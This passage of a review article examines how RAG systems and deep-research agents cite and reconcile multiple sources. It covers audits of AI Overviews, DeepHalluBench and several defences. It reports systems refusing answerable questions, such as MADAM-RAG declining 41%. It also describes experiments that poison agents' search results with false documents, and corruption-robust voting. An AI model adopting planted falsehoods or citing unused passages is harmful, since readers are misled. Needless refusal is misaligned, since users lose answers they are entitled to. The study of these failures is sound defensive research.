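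With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The model was right more than twice as often, and with 200 questions that gap is too large to be luck. But 11% may be too low a baseline. Naphade also found that earlier documents have more influence, so a model that always named the first one might beat random guessing without using any information about how it reached its answer.

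Redundancy probably explains part of the low score. On average, between four and five documents support each side, so removing one may have little effect. The "correct" answer is the document with the largest effect, so if all the effects are tiny, it is close to random. Naphade doesn't report how large the effects were. Llama's average probability of "yes" was 68.1% without documents and 68.8% with all of them, which suggests small effects, but larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

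A rough calculation shows how much redundancy would have to explain. Suppose the correct document is random on a share r of the questions, and the model always names the right one on the rest. Then

0.11 · r + 1 · (1 − r) = 0.26,

which gives r ≈ 0.83. Redundancy could account for the whole shortfall only if it made about five questions in six meaningless. If it affected half of them, the model would still be right on only 41% of the others. Naphade's practical conclusion, that nobody should rely on a model's own account of which document mattered, therefore seems sound for this model. A fairer test would leave out questions on which no single removal had a clear effect.

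A citation may also point to a passage that the model didn't use to write its answer. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, and added them to a passage it had not cited. When the same words appeared in its answer again, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had judged that passage relevant. The researchers call this post-rationalization because the model seems to write the answer first and then look for a passage with matching words.

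Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and found lower rates, between 9% and 15% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

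These citations clearly depend partly on wording. It is harder to establish whether they were unfaithful, because the test can't show which passage produced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may simply be citing one that now contains the claim's words.

### Saying which source holds which position

When sources conflict, a good answer has to attribute each position to its source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this one step in a rubric for scoring search agents' answers. A judge goes through the steps in order, and the first failure determines the score.

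| Score | First problem found |
|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no citation to a relevant document |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports it |
| 3 | The cited sources all trace back to one origin |
| 4 | The answer ignores a conflict |
| 5 | It mentions a conflict but not who holds which position, or it misstates what agreeing sources establish |
| 6 | It weighs the conflicting sources badly |
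| 7 | None |

One of the rubric's examples of a failing answer is "Some sources say yes, others say no." A passing example names an approval letter from the US drug regulator saying that a drug is approved for early-stage use, and an older health blog saying that it isn't approved yet. For the ferry, "Two sources give March 2011 and one gives October 2012" would probably fail, although it is accurate. "The local newspaper gives March 2011, but the harbour board's own report gives October 2012" should pass that step, and it is more useful because the reader can judge who is more likely to know. The rubric doesn't specify whether citation numbers after each date would be enough.

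Zhao and colleagues applied an earlier version of the rubric to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had already passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), all the cited pages traced back to one origin. Another 32 ignored a conflict between sources, and 16 mentioned one without properly attributing the positions. Only five answers passed every step for conflicting sources. The number of ignored conflicts may be higher than 32, because the judge did not check for them in answers that had failed an earlier step.

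Because of the order of the steps, an answer that cites only the harbour board scores 2, but citing two pages that copied the board's report as well raises the score to 3 without improving the evidence. A single source can also be enough, particularly when it is the organization that ran the ferry.

Models differ widely in how well they apply the rubric. On a benchmark of 1,160 cases, GLM-5.3-Flash gave the correct score 87% of the time and Qwen3 4B only 38%. Ordinary answers may be harder to score than the benchmark's, because Zhao and colleagues rewrote the benchmark answers to fit particular scores, and human experts removed 332 cases where they disagreed with AI judges' verdicts.

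## How do AI search engines and research agents fare in use?

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacks support in the pages they cite. The researchers sent Google 55,393 trending US searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an Overview for 14% of all the searches and 65% of those worded as questions. An LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the pages its Overview cited. Petrova (2026) reported the finding on November 2 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*.

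| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
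| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%. The study separates unsupported claims from contradicted ones, but it doesn't measure misattribution. A claim passes if any page cited in the Overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page.

Disputed claims count as failures here. If any support were enough for a claim to pass, the failure rate would be 9.6%. The 1.4% doesn't measure how often sources disagree, because it leaves out pages that Google didn't cite and points that the Overview didn't mention.

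### Is one in nine too high?

Xu and colleagues did not check posts and videos on social media, which make up 14% of the citations. They calculate that if this material supported every failed claim it could have supported, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. That figure is too low, because a claim that a video supports but another cited page contradicts would still be disputed. If social media is counted as support only for claims that no other cited page mentions, the rate falls to about 6.7%.

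Weather searches also inflate the figure. Overviews quote live temperatures and forecasts, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. In the climate category, which consists largely of such searches, only 48% of claims passed. The checker seems reliable, since its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 cases and were too lenient in the other two.

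The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of Overviews had at least one that failed. That percentage may matter more to readers than the share of claims that failed.

Neither rate applies to Google searches in general. More than half of the searches in the sample were about sports, and trending topics are often too new for many pages to cover them. Health claims passed 95% of the time, but they came from only 74 Overviews. Xu and colleagues describe the system only as a custom Gemini model, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the version Google runs now. They also didn't run the same check on summaries written by people, so the study doesn't show whether a careful person would do better.

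### Chatbots against search engines

The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, compared AI answers with ordinary search in August 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the testers put these questions to six chatbots and four search engines. All six chatbots caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

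Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, though NPR notes that the need for caution depends on the product.

The test doesn't explain the difference between chatbots and summaries. A summary may come from a cheaper model, use different pages or leave less room to correct the question. Thirty questions give only a rough score for any one product. If a chatbot handled 27 of them well, its true success rate could be from about 73% to 98%. Every question contained a falsehood, so the results don't show how these products handle real disputes, in which both sides deserve a mention.

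Other audits in 2026 were less reassuring. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing an article that falsely claimed eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition against their president. The article came from one of 13 fake news sites that the French government's agency against foreign interference says are run by Chinese state media employees.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. Before publication, a search may find no correction. If a model still gave misinformation after publication, either the search missed the correction or the model didn't follow it, and these faults need different remedies.

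### Answers that change from day to day

An audit that asks each question once will miss some errors. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, covers ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. For this report, they annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand.

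Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, and others gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rule differed between its four nations. The second error is typical with complementary documents, because a page about England can be correct and still mislead a reader in Scotland. Clear failures of consistency were rarer, with only a handful found, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

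An answer can change because the search returns different pages, the company updates the model, or the model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of other days. A single test has a 10% chance of finding an error, while seven daily tests have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of finding at least one. Daily testing is therefore much better at finding unstable answers, though 22 questions are too few to estimate how common such answers are.

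### How a research agent differs from a single search

Research agents, such as the "deep research" modes of Gemini and ChatGPT, plan a task, search, read the results and take notes, which they use to decide what to search for next. After many rounds, they write a report.

This gives an error more time to affect later steps. Suppose an agent investigating the invented Kestrel Bay ferry finds the newspaper first and notes that the service ended in March 2011. It may then search for events in early 2011 that could explain the closure, and never find the harbour board's report about October 2012. The final report could cite a real page for every sentence and still give the wrong date and cause.

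If each step introduces an error with probability e and the agent never corrects one, the chance of finishing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 2% chance of error, an agent has about a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without one. Real agents can correct themselves, however, since a later search may find the harbour board's report. Extra steps give an agent more chances both to make errors and to notice them, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

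### Six agents on DeepHalluBench

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole research process instead of only the final report. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, which first appeared in January 2026, sorts failures into four types whose initials spell PING.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example with the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A planned step relies on an earlier false claim | After wrongly noting that the ferry sank, the agent searches for the wreck |
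| Intent | The plan drifts from the question or ignores part of it | The user asks when and why, and the agent looks only for the date |
| Noise-induced | The agent finds relevant evidence but doesn't use it | The agent opens the harbour board's report and leaves it out |
| Grounding | A claim has no support in the pages, or cites the wrong one | The report blames fuel prices |

Only grounding failures are hallucinations in the usual sense of unsupported statements. An agent that ignores half of a question has made a mistake but hasn't necessarily said anything false.

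Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. They reconstructed each run from the plans, searches and summaries that the product displayed, so their analysis leaves out any reasoning the companies hide. In the table, a claim is fabricated if none of the pages the agent retrieved support it, and misattributed if the page it cites doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. The score for unused evidence runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

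| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence | Parts of the question ignored | Steps based on an earlier false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
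| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Misattribution was about as common as fabrication for Gemini and Qwen, and twice as common as fabrication for Salesforce. An audit that counts a claim as supported if any cited page supports it, as the AI Overviews study did, could miss many misattributions.

The rates are too high to represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that provoke errors. They ran two other open-source agents on about 320 candidate tasks and kept the 75 with the worst scores. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, each made by changing a detail in a solvable one.

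Half of the 100 tasks called for a short answer or a refusal. The agents did badly on these, even though Zhan and colleagues ran each task twice and gave credit if either run was right. Gemini correctly answered 3 of the 25 solvable questions and declined none of the 25 unsolvable ones. Salesforce declined 20 of the unsolvable questions but answered none of the solvable ones correctly. It had the best overall score on these 50 tasks, 40%, but a program that always declined would have scored 50%.

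The paper cites 2025 launch pages for the five commercial agents and doesn't give their model versions, so these scores probably describe systems that the companies have since replaced. A newer model alone may not fix the errors, though. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent, the share of errors late in the run fell only from 43.4% to 42.7%. That test used just 20 tasks, and GPT-5 is now old too.

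### Do early errors spread?

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which early errors cause later ones. At most 1.8% of any agent's planned steps relied on an earlier false claim, but the effect may be more common than this figure suggests, because it doesn't count false claims that lead to further false claims.

The researchers identified such chains by linking an error to an earlier one when the earlier claim implied it. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their work for this. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

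That sounds like strong evidence, but early errors have more later errors to link to. Suppose errors occur evenly throughout a run and the links join random pairs of them. The earlier error in a pair then falls in the first third with probability

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 56%.

The reported figure is therefore close to what chance would produce. Two errors can also match because both came from the same bad page, without one causing the other. Early errors may well spread, but this analysis is weak evidence that they do.

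### Do agents stick with what they read first?

As a run went on, the agents also used far fewer of the passages they retrieved, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that agents stop attending to new evidence once early findings fill their context.

The decline may have a more innocent explanation. An agent has little reason to use a relevant page that only repeats what it has already noted. People taking notes presumably also write less from their tenth article than from their first. No people did these tasks for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is a fault.

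The researchers also report that agents prefer evidence that many passages repeat, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They grouped similar passages and found that, among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group has more chances to be counted. If every passage is equally likely to go unused, independently of the others, large groups need to be only about 1.65 times the size of small ones to produce the whole gap (0.836^1.65 ≈ 0.744). The preference may still be real, since models given a fixed set of documents show it too.

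### When a document supports a false conclusion

A better way to test whether false information spreads is to insert it at a chosen point. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* reports a July 2026 experiment of this kind with 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers chose a false conclusion and generated credible-looking documents that supported it. They placed the documents in the agents' private search results and published nothing on the web.

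An LLM judge counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it just mentioned, quoted or refuted it. Without the documents, no report adopted it. The table gives the adoption rates with three documents for two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. The individual figures were calculated from the averages and differences in the paper.

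| Model | DeerFlow | WebThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 65% | 60% |

The strongest model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, wasn't the most resistant in either agent. It also wrote the misleading documents and judged the reports, which could have affected its scores.

Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial agent in the study, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate fell to 8% when the documents named institutions with little authority, so the agent takes the authority of a source into account. However, the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as user files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a random web page.

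The adoption rate depended much more on when the documents arrived than on their rank in the search results. Averaged over the six open-source combinations, it was 40.5% when they arrived before the research began, 44.2% during it and 85.5% just before the agent wrote its report.

Late documents had more influence than early ones, so the agents did not simply anchor on what they read first. This is probably because later research can displace an early document, while no research follows one that arrives at the end. False information from the very start still reached the conclusions of about two in five reports. This is better evidence than the chains in DeepHalluBench that early errors can survive a long process.

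An agent's design affects how often false documents mislead it. When the documents arrived early, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 28% of reports and DeerFlow in 53%. WebThinker splits a task into smaller questions and condenses what it reads, which may discard some of the false material. DeerFlow passes documents more directly to the part that writes the report. When the documents arrived just before writing, WebThinker no longer did better, with rates of 88% for WebThinker and 83% for DeerFlow.

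None of these percentages is the error rate a user should expect. That rate is roughly

P(false conclusion) = P(agent finds a convincing false document) × P(agent adopts it),

and the experiment measures only the last factor. False pages seem to be uncommon near the top of Google's results, but an agent that reads hundreds of pages is more likely to encounter one than a person who reads three. The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show how many people would have believed the same documents.

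### How much did the defences help?

The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was a prompt telling the agent to treat information as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed it. The other was an additional agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and then revised the report. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
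|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt to verify | 37–57% |
| Agent that checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The models could often recognize the false documents when that was their only task. In an earlier check with web search, all three had labelled every document in the experiment as misleading. The researchers kept only documents that five models had labelled this way, so the result overstates how well the models spot falsehoods in general. Still, it suggests that the agents failed largely because they didn't check what they read.

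Both defences together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination reduced adoption from 76% to 62%, while each defence alone reduced it further, to 57% and 58%. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the misleading documents, so it may have found them again and accepted them as confirmation. All these models predate September 2026, and newer ones may check more thoroughly without a special prompt, but even a stronger checker would have a problem if its search returned the same misleading documents.

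## What makes answers from several documents more reliable?

Developers can make answers more reliable when the system chooses documents, when models read them, and when the generator decides whether to answer. A remedy that works for documents related in one way often does harm when they are related in another. For example, a majority vote can overrule a false page, but it also hides the minority side of a genuine dispute.

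### Choosing the documents

A program can delete exact copies before the generator receives them, which removes one source of double counting. Paraphrases are harder to catch. A common way to limit them is a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which picks passages one at a time. The next passage is the one, d, with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, c),

where c ranges over the passages picked so far, sim is the similarity of two vectors, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety.

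Such a rule can remove contradictory statements as well as repeated ones. "The ferry stopped in March 2011" and "The ferry stopped in October 2012" share most of their words, so their vectors may be nearly as close as those of two paraphrases. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, tested this on 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata, each with a paraphrase and a contradiction. Paraphrases and contradictions overlapped in one cluster in the vectors from a small network. A larger network separated them better, but the boundary was still blurred.

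LLMs can make a similar mistake. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to look for contradictions between chunks of PDF documents. The model typically missed pairs that were identical except for one name or number. It mentioned the difference but called it immaterial. A filter for near-duplicates should therefore compare names, dates and numbers separately from the overall wording.

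*BayesRAG* (2026) favours pieces of evidence that support one another, which is the opposite of selecting for variety. On DocBench, a test of questions about documents with text and images, it scored 79.4%, compared with 72.4% for the best competing method. Favouring agreement makes sense when a chart and a paragraph in a report support each other, but on the open web it would also favour copies of the same text.

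### Scoring sources by how often they agree

A system can also give more weight to reliable sources, if it has some way to identify them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, present RA-RAG, which estimates reliability without knowing any correct answers:

1. Give all N sources the same weight.
2. Answer a set of test questions from each source separately. For each question, the answer with the greatest total weight wins.
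3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions on which it has no information. Call this share w.
4. Set the source's new weight to N · w − 1, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

RA-RAG goes through its sources from most to least reliable until it has found four with relevant documents. It then takes a vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability. One question in the study was when season 8 of the series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. The correct source had an estimated reliability of 0.89, and the other two had 0.26 and 0.32, so its answer won.

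Consulting only four relevant sources is almost as accurate as consulting all of them. With 1,000 simulated sources, GPT-4o mini was right 76.8% of the time when it consulted four, with about nine model calls per question, and 78.0% of the time when it consulted all 1,000. The reliability estimates were also fairly accurate on real, fact-checked claims. One politician's claims were true 16.5% of the time and RA-RAG estimated 17.5%, while for another the figures were 60.6% and 53.9%. But politicians' claims attract a lot of news coverage, and Hwang and colleagues warn that specialized topics offer fewer sources to compare.

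The method fails when sources copy one another. Suppose five websites answer ten test questions. Three of them carry the same text, which is wrong on four questions, while the other two work independently and get all ten right. In the first round, the copies win the vote on those four questions by three to two, so each copy gets a score of 1. The two accurate websites match the winning answers on only six questions and get 0.6. The new weights are 5 · 1 − 1 = 4 for each copy and 5 · 0.6 − 1 = 2 for each accurate website, so the copies win the same four questions by 12 to 4 in the next round, and further rounds don't change the result.

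If the system first merges the three copies into one, the two accurate websites outnumber it and the scores are correct. The system therefore has to remove copies before this kind of scoring.

Hwang and colleagues' experiments probably understate the problem. In one, RA-RAG held up much better than ordinary RAG even when as many as seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time. That would hardly be possible if the seven had always given the same false answer, so their errors presumably varied.

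### Catching contradictions before storage

An organization that controls its document collection can look for contradictions before anyone asks a question. In Zahweh and colleagues' system, GPT-4o mini compares each new chunk with similar ones from other files. If it finds a contradiction, a person decides whether to keep the old text, the new text or both, or to write a replacement.

The researchers tested the check with 100 documents and revised versions of them in which some answers were false. The revisions had changed the relevant passage for 200 of the 500 questions. An altered chunk reached the generator for 85% of these 200 questions without the check and for 18% with it.

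The check improved answers much less. With ordinary vector search, accuracy on the 200 questions was 66.5% before the revisions arrived, 61.0% when the system admitted them all, and 63.5% with the check. The gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Even without the check, only 3.5% of answers contained the false value, and the generator was more likely to decline to answer. When a second model re-ranked the chunks, admitting the revisions raised the share of refusals from 32.0% to 42.5%.

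The experiment also assumed a reviewer who always chose correctly. The check would catch only 59.5% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It suits policies and product specifications better than web search, where nobody can review every new page.

### One agent per document

MADAM-RAG, which its developers released in 2025 along with the RAMDocs dataset, gives each document to a separate agent, meaning a separate call to the same language model. It works as follows:

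1. Each agent receives the question and one document and writes an answer with its reasons.
2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined one. It can list several answers that are all valid and leave out those it judges false.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's summary and keeps or revises its own answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no agent changes its answer from one round to the next, or until three rounds have passed. The user receives the aggregator's last answer.

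An agent with the only document about Felix Grundy can keep arguing for Felix's dates even if three other agents have documents about Joseph Grundy.

The developers tested MADAM-RAG on three datasets. AmbigDocs has questions about namesakes. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, has contexts that lack the answer, contradict themselves or contradict common knowledge. The developers used the 1,000 contradictory ones, each with one correct answer. RAMDocs combines these difficulties in 500 questions taken from AmbigDocs, which can have several valid answers, each supported by a different number of documents. Other documents are irrelevant or contain misinformation, made by replacing a correct name with a plausible wrong one.

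The table gives the percentage of responses that include every correct answer and no wrong one. Astute RAG is a competing system that groups the documents and the model's parametric knowledge into consistent clusters and answers from the most reliable one.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
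| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | All documents in one prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | All documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG came first in every comparison, but the headline gains reported for Llama, 11.4 points on AmbigDocs and 15.8 on FaithEval, are each measured against the weaker of the two baselines. Against the stronger one, the gains are 4.0 and 6.0 points. On RAMDocs, Llama's gain over the best baseline is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. Qwen's gains are more convincing, at 11.5 to 13.1 points on the first two datasets and 5.6 on RAMDocs.

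The aggregator seems to matter more than the debate, at least on RAMDocs. After one round, using an aggregator instead of joining the agents' answers raised F1, which combines completeness and precision, from 59.8 to 68.6. Without an aggregator, two more rounds of debate raised F1 by only 3.6 points. Debate helped more on FaithEval, where two extra rounds without an aggregator raised accuracy by 21.1 points.

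MADAM-RAG's score also fell less than the single prompt's when one valid answer had more documents than the other. With one document for one answer and up to three for the other, the single prompt lost up to 8%. Every method's score fell as the number of false documents rose. The single prompt and Astute RAG each lost 46%, and MADAM-RAG's score remained the highest.

With ten documents and three rounds, MADAM-RAG makes up to 33 model calls, while the single prompt needs one. Some of the gain may come from the extra calls. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compared debate without retrieved documents to self-consistency, in which one model answers a question many times and its most common answer is the final one. When both had the same budget, self-consistency was the strongest baseline on Qwen 2.5 7B, but debate was the strongest on two other models. The MADAM-RAG paper doesn't include such a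 comparison.

This design did badly with a newer model. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5 mini and tested it on 921 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten retrieved passages, at least one of which contained the answer. With no false documents added, MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 41.4%, while ordinary RAG with the same model answered about 92% correctly. If no question was counted as both correct and unanswered, MADAM-RAG gave wrong answers to only about 2%, so nearly all its failures were refusals.

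One possible reason is that most of the ten agents had a passage without the answer, and their "don't know" replies outnumbered the useful ones. Korn's version also differed from the published description in that agents read one another's raw answers instead of the aggregator's summary. Korn took this from the developers' code and thinks such differences may have contributed to the refusals.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on RAMDocs, but it measured how well they removed conflicting snippets, not how well they answered questions. Models that judged all the snippets directly tended to remove too many, while locating the conflicts step by step preserved more useful evidence.

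### What a vote can guarantee

Reading documents separately also makes it possible to prove that a few false documents can't change the answer. Suppose a model reads ten documents one at a time. Seven give answer X, two give Y and one doesn't answer the question, so X wins the vote. If someone replaces two of the documents, the worst case is that two votes for X become votes for Y, and X still wins by five to four. Replacing three documents can make Y win by five to four.

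In general, replacing r documents can't change the winner if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2r,

because each replacement can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Here the lead is 5, which is more than 4 but less than 6.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG on this idea. They mostly consider new pages that push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. In that case, the winner's lead among the remaining documents must be larger than the number of new pages.

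Free-text answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from only the frequent ones. For longer texts, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate documents, much as RAG-Token did in 2020. If no token is clearly more probable than the others, it uses the one the model would have written without any documents. False pages can't affect that token, but the retrieved documents may not support it.

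On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody had tampered with the documents, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, it guaranteed a correct answer as long as the number of false passages stayed within a set limit, which was one in ten in most of the experiments. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all now obsolete, though the logic of the vote doesn't depend on the model.

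The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that someone sets a limit on the number of false documents and that the correct ones outnumber them. Hwang and colleagues found that RobustRAG did worse than a simple majority vote when sources varied in reliability, because most of the retrieved documents were no longer trustworthy.

The vote also counts each copy of a report separately. If five of the seven documents for X are copies of one report, X has only three independent reports to Y's two, and replacing one report is enough to change the winner. The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so if all seven documents repeat the same mistake, RobustRAG guarantees the wrong answer.

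A successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), uses an entailment model to find pairs of separate answers that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of documents without a contradiction, using search rank to choose between candidate sets. For the Kestrel Bay ferry, the largest consistent set leaves out the harbour board's report, even if the travel site copied the newspaper.

### Answers that need two documents

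Reading each document separately fails when the documents complement each other. In the earlier HotpotQA question about *Kiss and Tell*, a model that reads either paragraph alone has to answer "I don't know", so the correct answer gets no votes.

RobustRAG can read documents in small groups instead, but larger groups weaken the guarantee. If the system randomly splits ten documents into five pairs, two particular documents have a 1/9 (11%) chance of being in the same pair. With two groups of five, the chance of being together rises to 4/9 (44%), but a single false document can then corrupt half of the votes.

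MADAM-RAG could in principle recover some of these answers, because each agent receives information about other documents through the aggregator's summary. AmbigDocs and RAMDocs don't test this, since each of their correct answers comes from a single document.

### Detecting the conflict before answering

Other remedies identify how the retrieved documents disagree before one model writes an answer from all of them. In the simplest version, the model names the type of conflict before answering. Several systems from 2026 detect conflicts in a separate step.

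Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a small model, Llama 3 8B, to score how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. If there are M candidates and a passage provides evidence eⱼ for candidate j, its belief in that candidate and its remaining ignorance are

bⱼ = eⱼ / (Σe + M) and u = M / (Σe + M).

Suppose there are two candidate dates for the ferry. The newspaper provides evidence of 8 for March 2011, and the harbour board's report provides the same for October 2012. For each source, belief is 8/10 = 0.8 and ignorance is 0.2. The conflict between the sources is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their joint ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system adds 60% of the conflict to the joint ignorance, which gives an uncertainty of 0.424. The generator answers directly if uncertainty is below 0.35 and abstains if it is 0.65 or higher. In between, as here, it explains that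 the sources disagree.

The system combines passages one after another, and their order can change the kind of answer it gives. The travel site provides the same evidence for March 2011 as the newspaper. If it is added before the board's report, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the generator explains the dispute. Adding it last lowers the uncertainty to 0.22 and the generator answers directly, so a copied page can be enough to hide a conflict.

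Hossain and colleagues tested the system on the ambiguous part of CRAG, a RAG benchmark, with Llama 3 70B as the generator. Self-RAG critiques the passages it retrieves and the text it generates, and Corrective RAG takes corrective steps when the retrieved documents look poor. The table gives percentages of responses.

| System | Contains a hallucination | Explains the conflict | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
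| Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

More frequent refusals probably account for most of the drop in hallucinations. If refusals contain no hallucinations, Corrective RAG hallucinated in 60% of the responses in which it answered (45.3/74.9), and EvidentialRAG did so in 57% (34.8/60.8). The researchers say that more frequent refusals aren't the only cause, because a measure of factual accuracy also rose. The clearer benefit is that EvidentialRAG explained conflicts more often.

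In another test, raising the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions to 28.4% and hallucinations to 32.1%. More direct answers should have led to more hallucinations, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't.

When EvidentialRAG declined to answer or gave no definite answer, it was justified 72.5% of the time and needlessly cautious in the rest. But on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need several compatible documents, it abstained on only 5.2% of questions, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG, with nearly the same accuracy. EvidentialRAG took 1.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

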